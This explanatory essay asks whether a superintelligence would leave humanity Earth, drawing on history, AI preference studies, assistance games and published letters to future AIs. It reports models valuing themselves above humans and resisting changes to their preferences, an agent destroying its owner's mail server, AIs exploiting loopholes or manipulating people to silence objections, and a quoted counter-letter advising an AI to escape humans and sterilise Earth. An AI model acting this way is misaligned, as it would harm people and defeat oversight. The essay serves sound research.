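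Native Americans lost their land even though some people cared about them. In 1830 the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act, which led to the expulsion of tens of thousands of people from the southeast, by only 102 votes to 97. Nearly half the members opposed it, but their opposition got Native Americans nothing, because the losing side in a vote doesn't get a proportional share of what it wanted. Concern for humans could lose in the same way inside an AI that didn't divide its resources among its preferences.

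Outside help was unreliable too. For a long time, Native nations could play Britain, France, Spain and the United States off against each other. But in the negotiations that ended the War of 1812, Britain demanded a separate territory for its Native allies, then dropped the demand to get peace. This precedent is discouraging if humans hope that one friendly AI could protect them from the rest. That AI would have to want humans to keep Earth more than it wanted whatever the other AIs offered it to stop protecting them.

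American courts sometimes sided with Native nations but couldn't make the government obey. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Soldiers drove the Cherokee west in 1838 anyway, and several thousand people died. In 1980 the Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

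It is hard to know how much of this history would carry over to AI, since both sides were human. Settlers wanted Native land largely because they needed the same soil, water and timber as the people already living there. A superintelligence wouldn't need farmland, though it might want the rock underneath. Having different needs could make coexistence easier, but it would also remove a reason for restraint, because settlers drank from the same rivers and would have harmed themselves by ruining them.

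Sympathy may not carry over to a superintelligence at all. The congressmen who opposed removal could easily imagine losing their own homes, and Indian officials recognise the Sentinelese as people like themselves. The gap in power in these cases was also far smaller than the one between humans and a superintelligence would be. The Sioux and their allies destroyed much of an American cavalry regiment at the Little Bighorn eight months before Congress took the Black Hills. No human party has been strong enough to ignore another completely and for ever.

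### How language models rank people and themselves

Present-day AI systems aren't human, so they avoid that problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure language models' preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 by answering A or B. The outcomes were described briefly, and included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect a model's answer.

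They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that a language model prefers x to y is

P = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. If two outcomes have the same average score, the language model chooses each half the time. If one scores a point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses it 84 percent of the time. If a language model constantly contradicted itself, no set of scores would fit its answers well. The scores fitted larger models' answers better, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 percent of the time.

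Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and valued other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. It also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these rankings. A model that must answer A or B can't answer that two people matter equally, so a slight leaning can look like a firm belief. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They think the forced choices reveal values that the direct answer hides, but the direct answer might better predict what the model would do. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-scoring option only a little over 60 percent of the time.

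The exchange rates depend on a further assumption. The researchers fitted a curve for the value of N units of each thing,

U = a ln(N) + b

and worked out how much of one thing was worth as much as another. If a differs between the two, there is no single rate. Suppose b is zero for both, and a is 1 for American lives and 1.2 for Japanese ones. Then 10 Japanese lives are worth about 16 American lives, but 1,000 are worth about 4,000. The rate per life more than doubles just because the numbers are bigger.

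The questions also leave out what matters most for Earth, because they never give a model the option to divide something between two parties. If GPT-4o really does rank itself above a middle-class American, we can infer which of them it would choose if only one could have something, but not whether it would give the other a billionth of something it could divide.

Some of the paper's other results are more relevant. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power, which relies on physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed. A superintelligence with the same aversion might prevent its concern for humans from fading as it reflected, but it would presumably keep its selfishness too.

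Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they learn from much of the same text. This weakens the hope that at least one AI in twenty would care about humans, since having twenty AIs is not much better than having one if they all have nearly the same values.

The researchers also tested patience by asking models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, money t months away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. If k is 0.1, waiting a month from now reduces the value by 9 percent, while waiting an extra month after five years reduces it by only 1.4 percent. An agent that discounts this way would find it much easier to promise to pause later for Earth's sake than to pause today. But GPT-4o has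 no use for $1,000, and might be answering as the people in its training data would.

No study shows what an AI does with a weaker agent's territory once nobody can stop it, because no AI has been in that position. Developers can still retrain or switch off the models they test. They have already trained most of them to sound considerate, so a considerate answer might come from real concern or only from that training. A selfish answer isn't strong evidence either, since developers can change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one to match a simulated citizens' assembly, which made it less politically biased.

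Good behaviour towards a weaker party is especially hard to interpret while that party still has some power. The United States signed the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie after two years of war in which the Sioux and their allies had forced it to abandon its forts along the route to Montana's goldfields. Nine years later it took the Black Hills, which the treaty had reserved for the Sioux, so signing the treaty was not proof that it respected Sioux land.

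## Whether the request would be understood as humans mean it

When the United States took the Black Hills, both sides at least knew which hills the treaty covered. Humans who asked a superintelligence to let them keep Earth couldn't count on that much agreement. The superintelligence would have to receive the request, know what people meant by it, and act on that meaning rather than another that the words allow.

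Exploiting a loophole in a request is easy to confuse with misunderstanding it. A child who is told not to eat any more biscuits, and then eats the cake, knows what the parents meant. The paper *Loopholes* describes a survey of parents in which this behavior was common and started at about age five or six, and notes that exploiting a loophole takes a fairly subtle understanding of what the other person wants. So if a superintelligence uploaded everyone and announced that humanity still had Earth, it wouldn't necessarily have misunderstood the request.

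### Talking to the stronger party

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay. Ants could clean pipes, look for leaks inside walls and move out of kitchens, and people would happily pay for all of it. People who doubt that a superintelligence would deal with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants, but they usually mean that ants are too weak to have anything worth buying.

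Grace supports this with a rough estimate for sweeping the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony of meat ants takes perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, so it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A million ants eat around 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, which she raises to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of cleaning.

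Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't talk to them, and this obstacle won't exist between AI and humans. She thinks the two sides need very few concepts in common, so a superintelligence needn't consider conversation hopeless even if its concepts are far beyond ours. For example, "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be extremely useful to ants and requires no advanced concepts. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an AI can't reliably share human values unless it can communicate in language. If so, AI can meet a requirement for sharing our values that ants can't, but this doesn't guarantee that it will share them.

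Grace is convincing about the first step, but her example is an easy one because the stronger party gives the instruction and the weaker party only has to walk away. With the request to keep Earth, the weaker party is asking, and the request has to limit an agent with far more options than the people asking, for a very long time. If ants could ask us to leave them a garden, we would still have to decide whether that ruled out mowing it, or building a shed next door that shaded it.

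### Knowing what people mean

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome you chose happens. Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building. You show the device her photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but you also want her healthy and not terrified, and you don't want the rescue to kill anyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that judges outcomes by all the standards you would use.

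The Outcome Pump story is about how much a goal has to contain before it is safe to pursue, so it bears on what a superintelligence would have to want, not on what it could understand. Some people have taken the story as a failed prediction that AI wouldn't understand human values, because the Pump has no concept of a mother, while even today's language models could explain why blowing up the building is a bad idea. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying he had never made that prediction.

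Today's AI systems do still fail through ignorance. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked the person to change a password, and it apparently didn't realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. A superintelligence probably wouldn't make that mistake. But the agent also faced a conflict between obeying its owner and protecting someone else's secret, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself settle whom to put first.

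A good listener can infer more than the literal meaning of the words. If a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table and someone asks for "the blue one", the words fit the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But someone who wanted the circle could have said "the circle", which fits only one object. In a simple model where speakers choose words in proportion to how well those words identify the object, the listener should be 60 percent sure that the speaker wants the blue square. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* applies this kind of reasoning to AI, and suggests that an AI with a roughly accurate model of the speaker could use it to infer what the speaker intended.

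The same reasoning favours the ordinary reading of the request. People who would be content to live as uploads, or on any warm planet, could have asked for that instead. When humans ask for Earth, a careful listener would infer that the place itself matters to them. If humans have a definite meaning in mind, a superintelligence would very probably know it.

### Whether a helper would ask first

Christiano expects an agent that cared slightly about humans to find out what they wanted the way people normally do. He argues that if we tried to help some creatures and they hated our help, most of us would try something else. We would ask them, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. He thinks Soares makes this sound much harder than it is.

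Soares agrees that a superintelligence could work out what would be good for people by their own standards, but doubts whether it would care about that, because there are so many other ways to satisfy someone's preferences. It might grant wishes, in which case only the most careful people would stay alive and well. It might go by what people say they want, by what their choices seem to reveal, or by their extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks people need something like this last reading, and that it is a small target among all the others. He asks what an AI would do with a baby, whose present preferences don't include growing up.

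Christiano answers with a story about a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One of the creatures says that humans gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little, so perhaps humans will let them all live and keep a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live, and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano finds this certainty strange. People who respect someone's preferences usually respect their independence too, and he doesn't think anyone needs a theory of extrapolated preferences to avoid killing everybody.

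Soares pictures a more gradual process, in which creatures without very consistent preferences agree to each change as it comes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compares them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who get the power to commit to them permanently. He also suspects that humans who met young aliens would try to teach them the meaning of friendship rather than give them what they asked for or leave them alone.

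One commenter said that if he were afraid of ruining some aliens, he wouldn't give them any power. Another suggested that the simplest way to respect weak agents is not to intervene at all. Not intervening is close to what humans would be asking for, so Christiano has the stronger argument about Earth. A request to be left alone takes much less interpretation than a request to be made happy. Soares's chain of regrettable choices also begins when somebody offers the creatures new powers, which a superintelligence that left people alone wouldn't do.

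A superintelligence might not want to leave humans entirely alone. Soares warns that even an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on one thing may instead spend them on something very similar that it likes better. If Anyone Builds It gives the example that people want to preserve nature, but many would, if they could, at least give an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to improve them in its own way.

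Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways an AI might care about "free people getting what they want". It could fulfil people's spiteful wishes as faithfully as their loving ones. It could enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put everyone's digitised brain into a simulation where the first person to master the system becomes dictator for ever. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Christiano's helper would avoid several of these outcomes, since people living under their distant ancestors' values would presumably complain.

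But complaints are only useful if they are people's own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that people's preferences change and that AI can change them. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for this, and finds that each either tends to produce influence people may not want or is too cautious. A superintelligence that stopped whenever people objected could prevent objections by choosing how to put the question or what children learned at school. Too much caution would be a serious fault in an assistant, but mostly welcome in a superintelligence that had promised to leave Earth alone.

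### Humans who serve ants

Christiano's rule also requires people to understand what they are objecting to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that they could if a superintelligence were as far above humans as humans are above ants. He sets aside whether an AI would obey by imagining that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He then writes short fictional memoirs by these humans to find out whether any arrangement would succeed by the ants' own standards.

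The humans in the first memoir build bridges for the ants and take great satisfaction in spearing anteaters. By the second memoir, they have found a way to get more of that satisfaction by farming anteaters. The farms cover much of the land, and the humans drop anteaters next to ant colonies to kill them there. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which makes the humans sad, but on average they are very satisfied. AI researchers have many stories about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. In most of them, somebody could have seen the problem coming, but Conitzer's ants couldn't have foreseen the anteater farms, or understood them even if the humans had tried to explain afterwards.

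In the sixth memoir, the ants have made the Ant Hill sacred, so the humans may not move or change it, but they may do whatever else they like to keep the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Meanwhile, laboratories full of scientists cover Mars, and humans are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing Sun.

This is very close to what humans would be asking of a superintelligence, and Conitzer allows that some people might find it acceptable. He objects that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, and that it seems odd to devote a universe to one species. Neither objection counts much against the request, because people asking only for Earth have already given up the other planets, and the superintelligence would be using those for its own purposes. More seriously,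 he isn't sure that anyone could neatly separate what the stronger party may change from what it may not.

The narrator of the seventh memoir is an engineer who works on spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably want to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could see other colonies develop faster. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour, though its members disagree about how to do so. Conitzer wonders whether there is a right answer, since an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant. The Council might just maximise pleasure minus pain, but that would be its own idea of what is good for ants.

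This is a problem for Soares as well as Christiano. The Council has ended up sending ants through space in rockets while trying to find the ants' extrapolated preferences, and Soares wants an AI to find roughly the same thing for humans.

Conitzer thinks many capable researchers work on methods that seem to fail in his stories because they have a less extreme AI in mind. It might be only slightly cleverer than the best human experts, or dangerous because it is fast or good at engineering, without understanding everything better than we do. He thinks a small gap in understanding is unlikely, partly because humans appeared so recently and physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He suggests that aligning a true superintelligence well might require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, people could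 feel somewhat easier about leaving decisions to it. He doesn't think the task is hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent solutions to problems they can't efficiently solve exactly.

The comparison with ants probably exaggerates the gap, because ants can't study humans, whereas people can learn new concepts. *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about understanding the inner workings of AI, says that human and machine concepts only partly overlap and that people should expand theirs by studying the machines. Conitzer considers a similar idea and replies that nobody can be confident that people can understand everything important. People who had lost control would also need the superintelligence's cooperation to study it.

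However, a weaker party can forbid things it doesn't understand. The people of North Sentinel Island object to anyone landing, by whatever means. After the 2004 tsunami, one of them aimed an arrow at an Indian helicopter, which he could do without knowing what a helicopter was. But satellites photograph the island, and the sea around it is rising because people elsewhere burn oil and coal. The islanders have had no chance to say whether their demand that outsiders keep out covers either of these.

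### What the words would allow

The request is for humanity to keep Earth, habitable and under human direction, while the superintelligence takes everything else. Each part of that request could be satisfied in ways that hardly anyone would want.

| Words | An outcome that fits them | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" | Humans have Earth for another century | Everything after that |
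| "Earth" | The planet stays, but the Moon goes with everything else | Most of the tides |
| "Habitable" | About 3 percent less sunlight reaches the ground | Roughly 6 degrees of warmth, as in the last ice age, which humans survived |
| "Humanity" | Ten thousand people live well and the rest die | Nearly everyone who asked |
| "Under human direction" | One person rules the planet for ever | Self-government |
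| "Everything else" | A swarm of collectors outside Earth's orbit blocks the view | The stars |

A superintelligence would know that people didn't mean any of the six outcomes in the table, so they matter only if it is looking for a way to satisfy the words of the request without giving people what they want. More careful drafting could remove these outcomes, but an agent looking for loopholes would find others, as the Outcome Pump did. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are mostly implicit and come from many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times, so nobody could write them all out as one mathematical function. If that is right, no wording of the request could cover everything people value.

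The request is harder to interpret when humans haven't settled on what it means. Suppose a government on Earth is about to start a nuclear war. If the superintelligence stops it, Earth is no longer fully under human direction, but allowing the war might leave Earth uninhabitable. In Conitzer's fifth memoir, a strict rule of restraint lets humans do only things that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use a fungicide, and the fungus destroys many colonies. Some people would want a superintelligence to protect humanity from an engineered plague, and others would call that the end of human rule.

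People also disagree about who counts as human. A few would gladly have their minds uploaded, while many would regard uploading as death. People left in charge of Earth might alter their genes or connect their brains to computers, and after a few thousand years their descendants might be very unlike us. A superintelligence that had promised Earth to humanity would have to decide whether these descendants still counted as human. If it banned such changes to avoid that decision, it would be directing human affairs.

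The people making the request would also be giving away every other planet on behalf of descendants who never agreed to it. If those descendants asked for Mars, the superintelligence could refuse and point to the original terms. It could instead offer to renegotiate, which sounds kinder, but then it could take Earth from any generation it persuaded to sell.

An interpretation of the request could easily leave out other species. Humans could probably breathe and eat on a planet where machines did the work of forests and bees, and that planet would be as habitable as the request literally requires. But most people who say "Earth" also mean its whales and elephants, even though they have never agreed on how much land elephants should have.

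A superintelligence could ask everyone and combine the answers. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), on machines that serve several people at once, notes that an impossibility theorem applies to them. Well-known results of this kind about voting show that with three or more possible outcomes, any rule for choosing among them either puts one person in charge or sometimes rewards people for misstating what they want. A superintelligence might detect the misstatements, but it would still have to choose how to weigh someone who wants to be an upload against someone who wants nobody uploaded. Knowing what each of them meant would not settle that choice.

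### Machines that learn what people want

Nobody can write out everything people want, so some researchers propose building machines that start out uncertain about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows what she wants, while the robot has only a probability for each possibility. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. If the robot sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

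In one of their examples, the human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. If c is the number of paperclips and s the number of staples, both players receive

θc + (1 − θ)s

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say θ is 0.52, so that she likes paperclips very slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that thought every value of θ equally likely, and assumed she was just doing what was best for herself, would then guess that θ was about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each to show that she likes both, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

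So the human has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either being told to. The robot may also ask questions. The best strategy for such games is usually far too hard to compute exactly. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the human can make her goal clear in a single step, if each player reasons about how the other will interpret an action. They tested their method on a simple task with building blocks.

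Assistance games support Christiano's view that a helper would ask, because a helper with better information can do more good with the same resources. This could be true even of a superintelligence that set aside only a billionth of its resources for humans, since a few questions would use almost none of that. But this result depends on the helper and the humans sharing a reward. Humans who had failed to set a superintelligence's goals would have no reason to think it was playing this game with them. If its goal differed slightly from theirs, it would ask about its own goal instead. The original model also assumes that θ never changes, so it doesn't address how far a superintelligence may influence what people want.

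In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might one day build an AI that does what humans mean. Its goal would be defined as whatever humans are trying to achieve, without listing what that is. They think such an AI is far beyond what present methods could reliably produce.

### Why watching people isn't enough

A superintelligence might try to learn what people want by observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't reveal it, even to an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. They treat a person as a goal R together with a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour π and has to find a p and an R for which

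p(R) = π

Any goal is consistent with how people behave, given some assumption about how they turn goals into actions. For example, people build sea walls and sign climate treaties. They could be doing this because they want a habitable Earth and are fairly sensible about getting one, but the behavior fits equally well if they want to ruin Earth and are exceptionally bad at it.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. Let −p be a planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Some silly explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, which has to include a detailed account of human error. One silly explanation is that people want nothing and just happen to act as they do, and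 another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment.

An observer that can't rule out any human goal also can't act safely. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer does, its choice would fall short of the best one under some possible human goal by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

Real people's goals are hard to infer from their behavior even without such perverse explanations. Someone who watched humanity burn coal for two centuries might conclude that it wanted a hotter planet, or that it wanted cheap energy and planned poorly. A superintelligence that drew the first conclusion could warm Earth by several degrees and believe it was helping.

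Telling a superintelligence what we want doesn't strictly escape the theorem, because speech is behaviour too. A person who wanted the opposite and always got things backwards would also say "please leave us Earth". But people don't interpret each other that way. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". They conclude that humans must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that a machine would need similar assumptions to reach similar conclusions.

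The theorem is even less discouraging for the request to keep Earth. A superintelligence that had learned from human writing would know how people interpret each other, even if it didn't adopt their assumptions. It could also follow Christiano's rule without solving the equation. To avoid actions people would object to, it would only need to predict their objections, and the theorem assumes that it can predict behaviour perfectly.

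The difficulty returns if the superintelligence can influence people. It could obey the rule by ensuring that nobody protests, perhaps by lying to people. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an AI as manipulative if it pushes people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own goals. To avoid this, an AI would have to know what people's goals were, which it can't learn from their behaviour alone.

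### When concepts stop fitting

A superintelligence might start out caring about humans and Earth in roughly the ordinary sense, then learn so much that it no longer thinks in those terms. The set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world is called its ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms may no longer be clearly defined objects in its model of the world. It then has to translate its goal into the new concepts before it can make any plans.

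De Blanc tried one method on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. His program looked for a translation between the two models under which each predicted the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. It matched the ends with the ends, and the middle of the five positions about half to the second of the old positions and half to the third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

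De Blanc says that his method is makeshift and would take far too much computation for a large model of the world. The example is still encouraging, because the agent kept its goal when the goal had a clear counterpart in the new model. Similarly, physicists kept using the concept of temperature after they learned about quantum mechanics. The concept of Earth seems likely to carry over too, because such a large object should be easy to identify in a new model.

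Concepts like "person" and "preference" may not be so robust. Habryka, who fears that an AI's concern for living people would fade as it reflected, compares these concepts to gods. Somebody from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We do nothing for them because we don't think they exist, not because we've become cruel. A superintelligence might come to think of human preferences in much the same way. Conitzer mentions a similar puzzle about what an AI should do for people who care what happens to ghosts.

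One reply to Habryka was that an agent doesn't need to know exactly what it cares about, because some options are good under most of the possibilities. Leaving people alive on Earth looks like one of these. It would suit the agent reasonably well whether it cared about human pleasure, human choices or human bodies.

Price could still spoil this. If the agent in the corridor had wanted to stand in the second position, it would now get about half its satisfaction from the new middle one. A superintelligence might come to treat an upload in the same way, as about half a person. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that leaving Earth intact could take up to a thousand times as many resources as uploading everyone. Let c be what the superintelligence would lose by leaving Earth intact, and w the value it puts on keeping people there. If uploads were worth half as much to it and used a thousandth of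 the resources, it would leave people on Earth only if

w − c > w/2 − c/1000

which means that w has to be about twice c. If w were between c and 2c, the superintelligence would have spared Earth had that been the only way to keep people, but it would upload them instead.

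## How the request has been made, and who could make it

If a superintelligence could come to prefer uploads to people on Earth, anyone who wants humanity to keep Earth has good reason to say so plainly. A few people have tried, by publishing letters to AIs that don't exist yet.

### Three letters

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, posted *Message to Any Future AI* in 2017 and revised it in 2021. He lists J. Storrs Hall and the artist George Widener among his predecessors. Hall began a 2007 book with an open letter asking future AIs to keep their consciences. Widener makes pictures out of numbers, which he hopes will interest a future AI in keeping people alive.

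Turchin addresses his letter to what he calls a Young AI, which is cleverer than people and improving itself but isn't yet superintelligent. He thinks publishing the letter online is enough, because he expects the AI to read everything about AI before it reads about subjects like flowers. He asks it to spend a millionth of its resources on acting as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controlled the galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars, far more than Earth needs. He doesn't define benevolence, because he thinks nearly every earlier attempt was flawed, but he suggests that it includes preventing deaths and not rewriting anyone's mind against their will.

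Turchin wrote a message offering a future AI about 40 reasons to spare humanity, most of which appeal to the AI's own goals. For example, its makers might have hidden a switch that turns it off if it rebels, or it might be in a simulation. It might regret killing everyone, which it couldn't undo. Turchin admits that many of his reasons are weak and hopes that at least one will work. He puts the chance that such a message would make a dangerous AI safer at around 1 percent, and calls it a last line of defence.

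One of his calculations weakens the request for Earth. To show how little the AI would gain by using people's atoms, he estimates that a space station for all of humanity would need 10 tonnes of material per person, or less than a hundred-billionth of the solid matter within easy reach. He still recommends keeping the whole planet, but tells the AI that this takes the most resources of any way to keep humans. Near the end of the letter, he makes a smaller request that an AI wanting to do the minimum could grant instead. If it must kill people, he asks it to do so late and painlessly, and to freeze or scan their brains first.

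In March 2023 the economist James Miller published a shorter letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, with Haggstrom, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. They ask the AI to spare humanity and suggest that it could easily keep people in conditions no worse than today's. They argue that it may discover a use for humans later, and that respecting human property would reassure other AIs it might want to trade with. They also warn that humanity's apparent weakness might be a trap, since armies have often pretended to retreat. They ask for a few centuries in which people could look for ways to be useful, and invite the AI to think of better reasons than theirs.

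The four writers promise to be kind to any superintelligence that treats humanity well, if they ever have power over it, but admit that they can't make this promise for everybody else or predict the superintelligence's goals. They encourage readers to share copies of the letter so that it ends up in the training data for future AIs.

Kanad Chakrabarti, a doctoral candidate at Goldsmiths in London, reworked this letter as *Epistle to the Successors* in 2024. His next version, Chakrabarti (2025), comes closest to asking for Earth and leaving the rest of the universe to the AI. He asks the AI not to "Replace" humans, by which he means killing or enslaving them, making them suffer more than they do now, or changing the ecological conditions they need to survive. In a footnote, he allows it to control the future of the reachable universe if it does none of these things.

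But Chakrabarti asks only for a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of human years", so humanity would keep Earth only temporarily. He adds his own reasons, including that human thinking might usefully complement the AI's, and that the AI could show Earth to aliens as a beautiful garden. He also concedes more than the others do. He expects his reader to know his arguments already and to be able to refute them, calls his own definition of "Replace" vague and inconsistent, and says that the project is probably quixotic.

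### A letter for the other side

Another LessWrong user answered the 2023 appeal with a counter-letter advising the AI how to escape from humans and what to do with them afterwards. The writer accepts that humans might be useful, but points out that people don't need a billion three-toed sloths to preserve the species. The writer suggests that the AI could keep a few thousand humans in a space habitat and turn off their life support if they misbehaved. It could then sterilise Earth so that nobody there built a rival. The writer also calls the warnings about traps and simulations "religion, targeted at AI", and compares the request for better arguments to a lawyer asking opposing counsel to make his case for him.

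The sloths are a serious problem for the letters, because an AI that wants humans for study, for company or to show aliens needs only a sample of them, and it could keep that sample without leaving humans the whole planet. Respect for property would protect more, including people's homes and farms, but only if the AI expected other AIs to judge it by how it treated human owners.

The argument that humans may turn out to be useful would also work only for a while. One reader of the 2023 appeal replied in the role of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. The AI would keep people around while it was unsure whether they would help, but it expected to become clever enough to find out, and advised them not to count on its uncertainty for long.

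### What a letter could add

*Epistle to the Successors* acknowledges two objections to writing such letters. A superintelligence might be so far beyond people that human arguments would make no sense to it, or it might already have an answer to every argument they could think of. Turchin replies that a Young AI could understand the arguments without having thought of them all, and that it might act differently if it met them early. That is possible, but an AI that spared people because of a bad argument would probably notice the mistake as it became smarter. An early letter would then only delay the decision, unless the AI had already bound itself to spare people.

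A letter adds hardly any information about what people want. A superintelligence that had read human novels, laws, prayers and medical records would know that most people want to live and that many are attached to Earth. It might learn from the letters which wishes the six writers would give up first, but it couldn't learn from six people what everyone else would give up first.

A request can matter even when the listener already knows what the asker wants. A surgeon who is certain that a patient wants an operation still needs his consent. A superintelligence that cared about consent might likewise treat an actual request differently from a wish it had inferred. Asking would help only if the superintelligence already gave humans some weight.

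Promises are a better reason to write to a future AI, because a promise can give it new information. A commenter under the 2017 version of *Message to Any Future AI* objected that Turchin's arguments were weak evidence, since he would argue against his own extermination whether or not he was right. Turchin replied that offers are different, because if he offers an AI ten paperclips for his life, his strong wish to live is a reason to think he will hand them over. He added that an AI couldn't discover by thinking alone that he had committed himself to asking a future friendly AI to run simulations.

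He is right that a commitment is a fact about the world, and that an AI might have to read about it to learn of it. But the commenter replied that he could be lying, and even an honest person can promise something he will never be able to deliver. In the 2021 version, Turchin claims to know a secret that would help most misaligned AIs get more of what they want. He says he would reveal it only in a benevolent world, but he also says an AI could learn it by scanning his brain and questioning the copy. An AI that believed him would therefore have a reason to keep his brain but no added reason to keep Earth.

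### Letters as training data

A letter might also work by slightly changing the kind of AI that developers produce, even if it never persuades a superintelligence of anything. Researchers have started to test whether texts about AI can have this effect.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several small language models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For one model, the researchers added millions of invented documents in which AIs faced tempting situations and behaved well. For another, they added documents in which AIs behaved badly. The additions made up about 1 percent of the text. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option, and asked what an AI assistant would do.

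| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios that matched the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they also helped in situations that the added documents didn't cover. Further training to make the models helpful and safe didn't erase the difference. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one whose training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of initial training worked nearly as well as adding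 them throughout.

This is good evidence that what people write about AI can influence how AIs behave, but much weaker evidence that a letter can. A letter of 4,000 tokens would need about 1.4 million copies to make up 1 percent of these models' training data, and the largest companies use far more text. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are far less capable than the best ones, that choosing between two options is much simpler than acting in the world, and that they didn't use the reasoning training that is now common.

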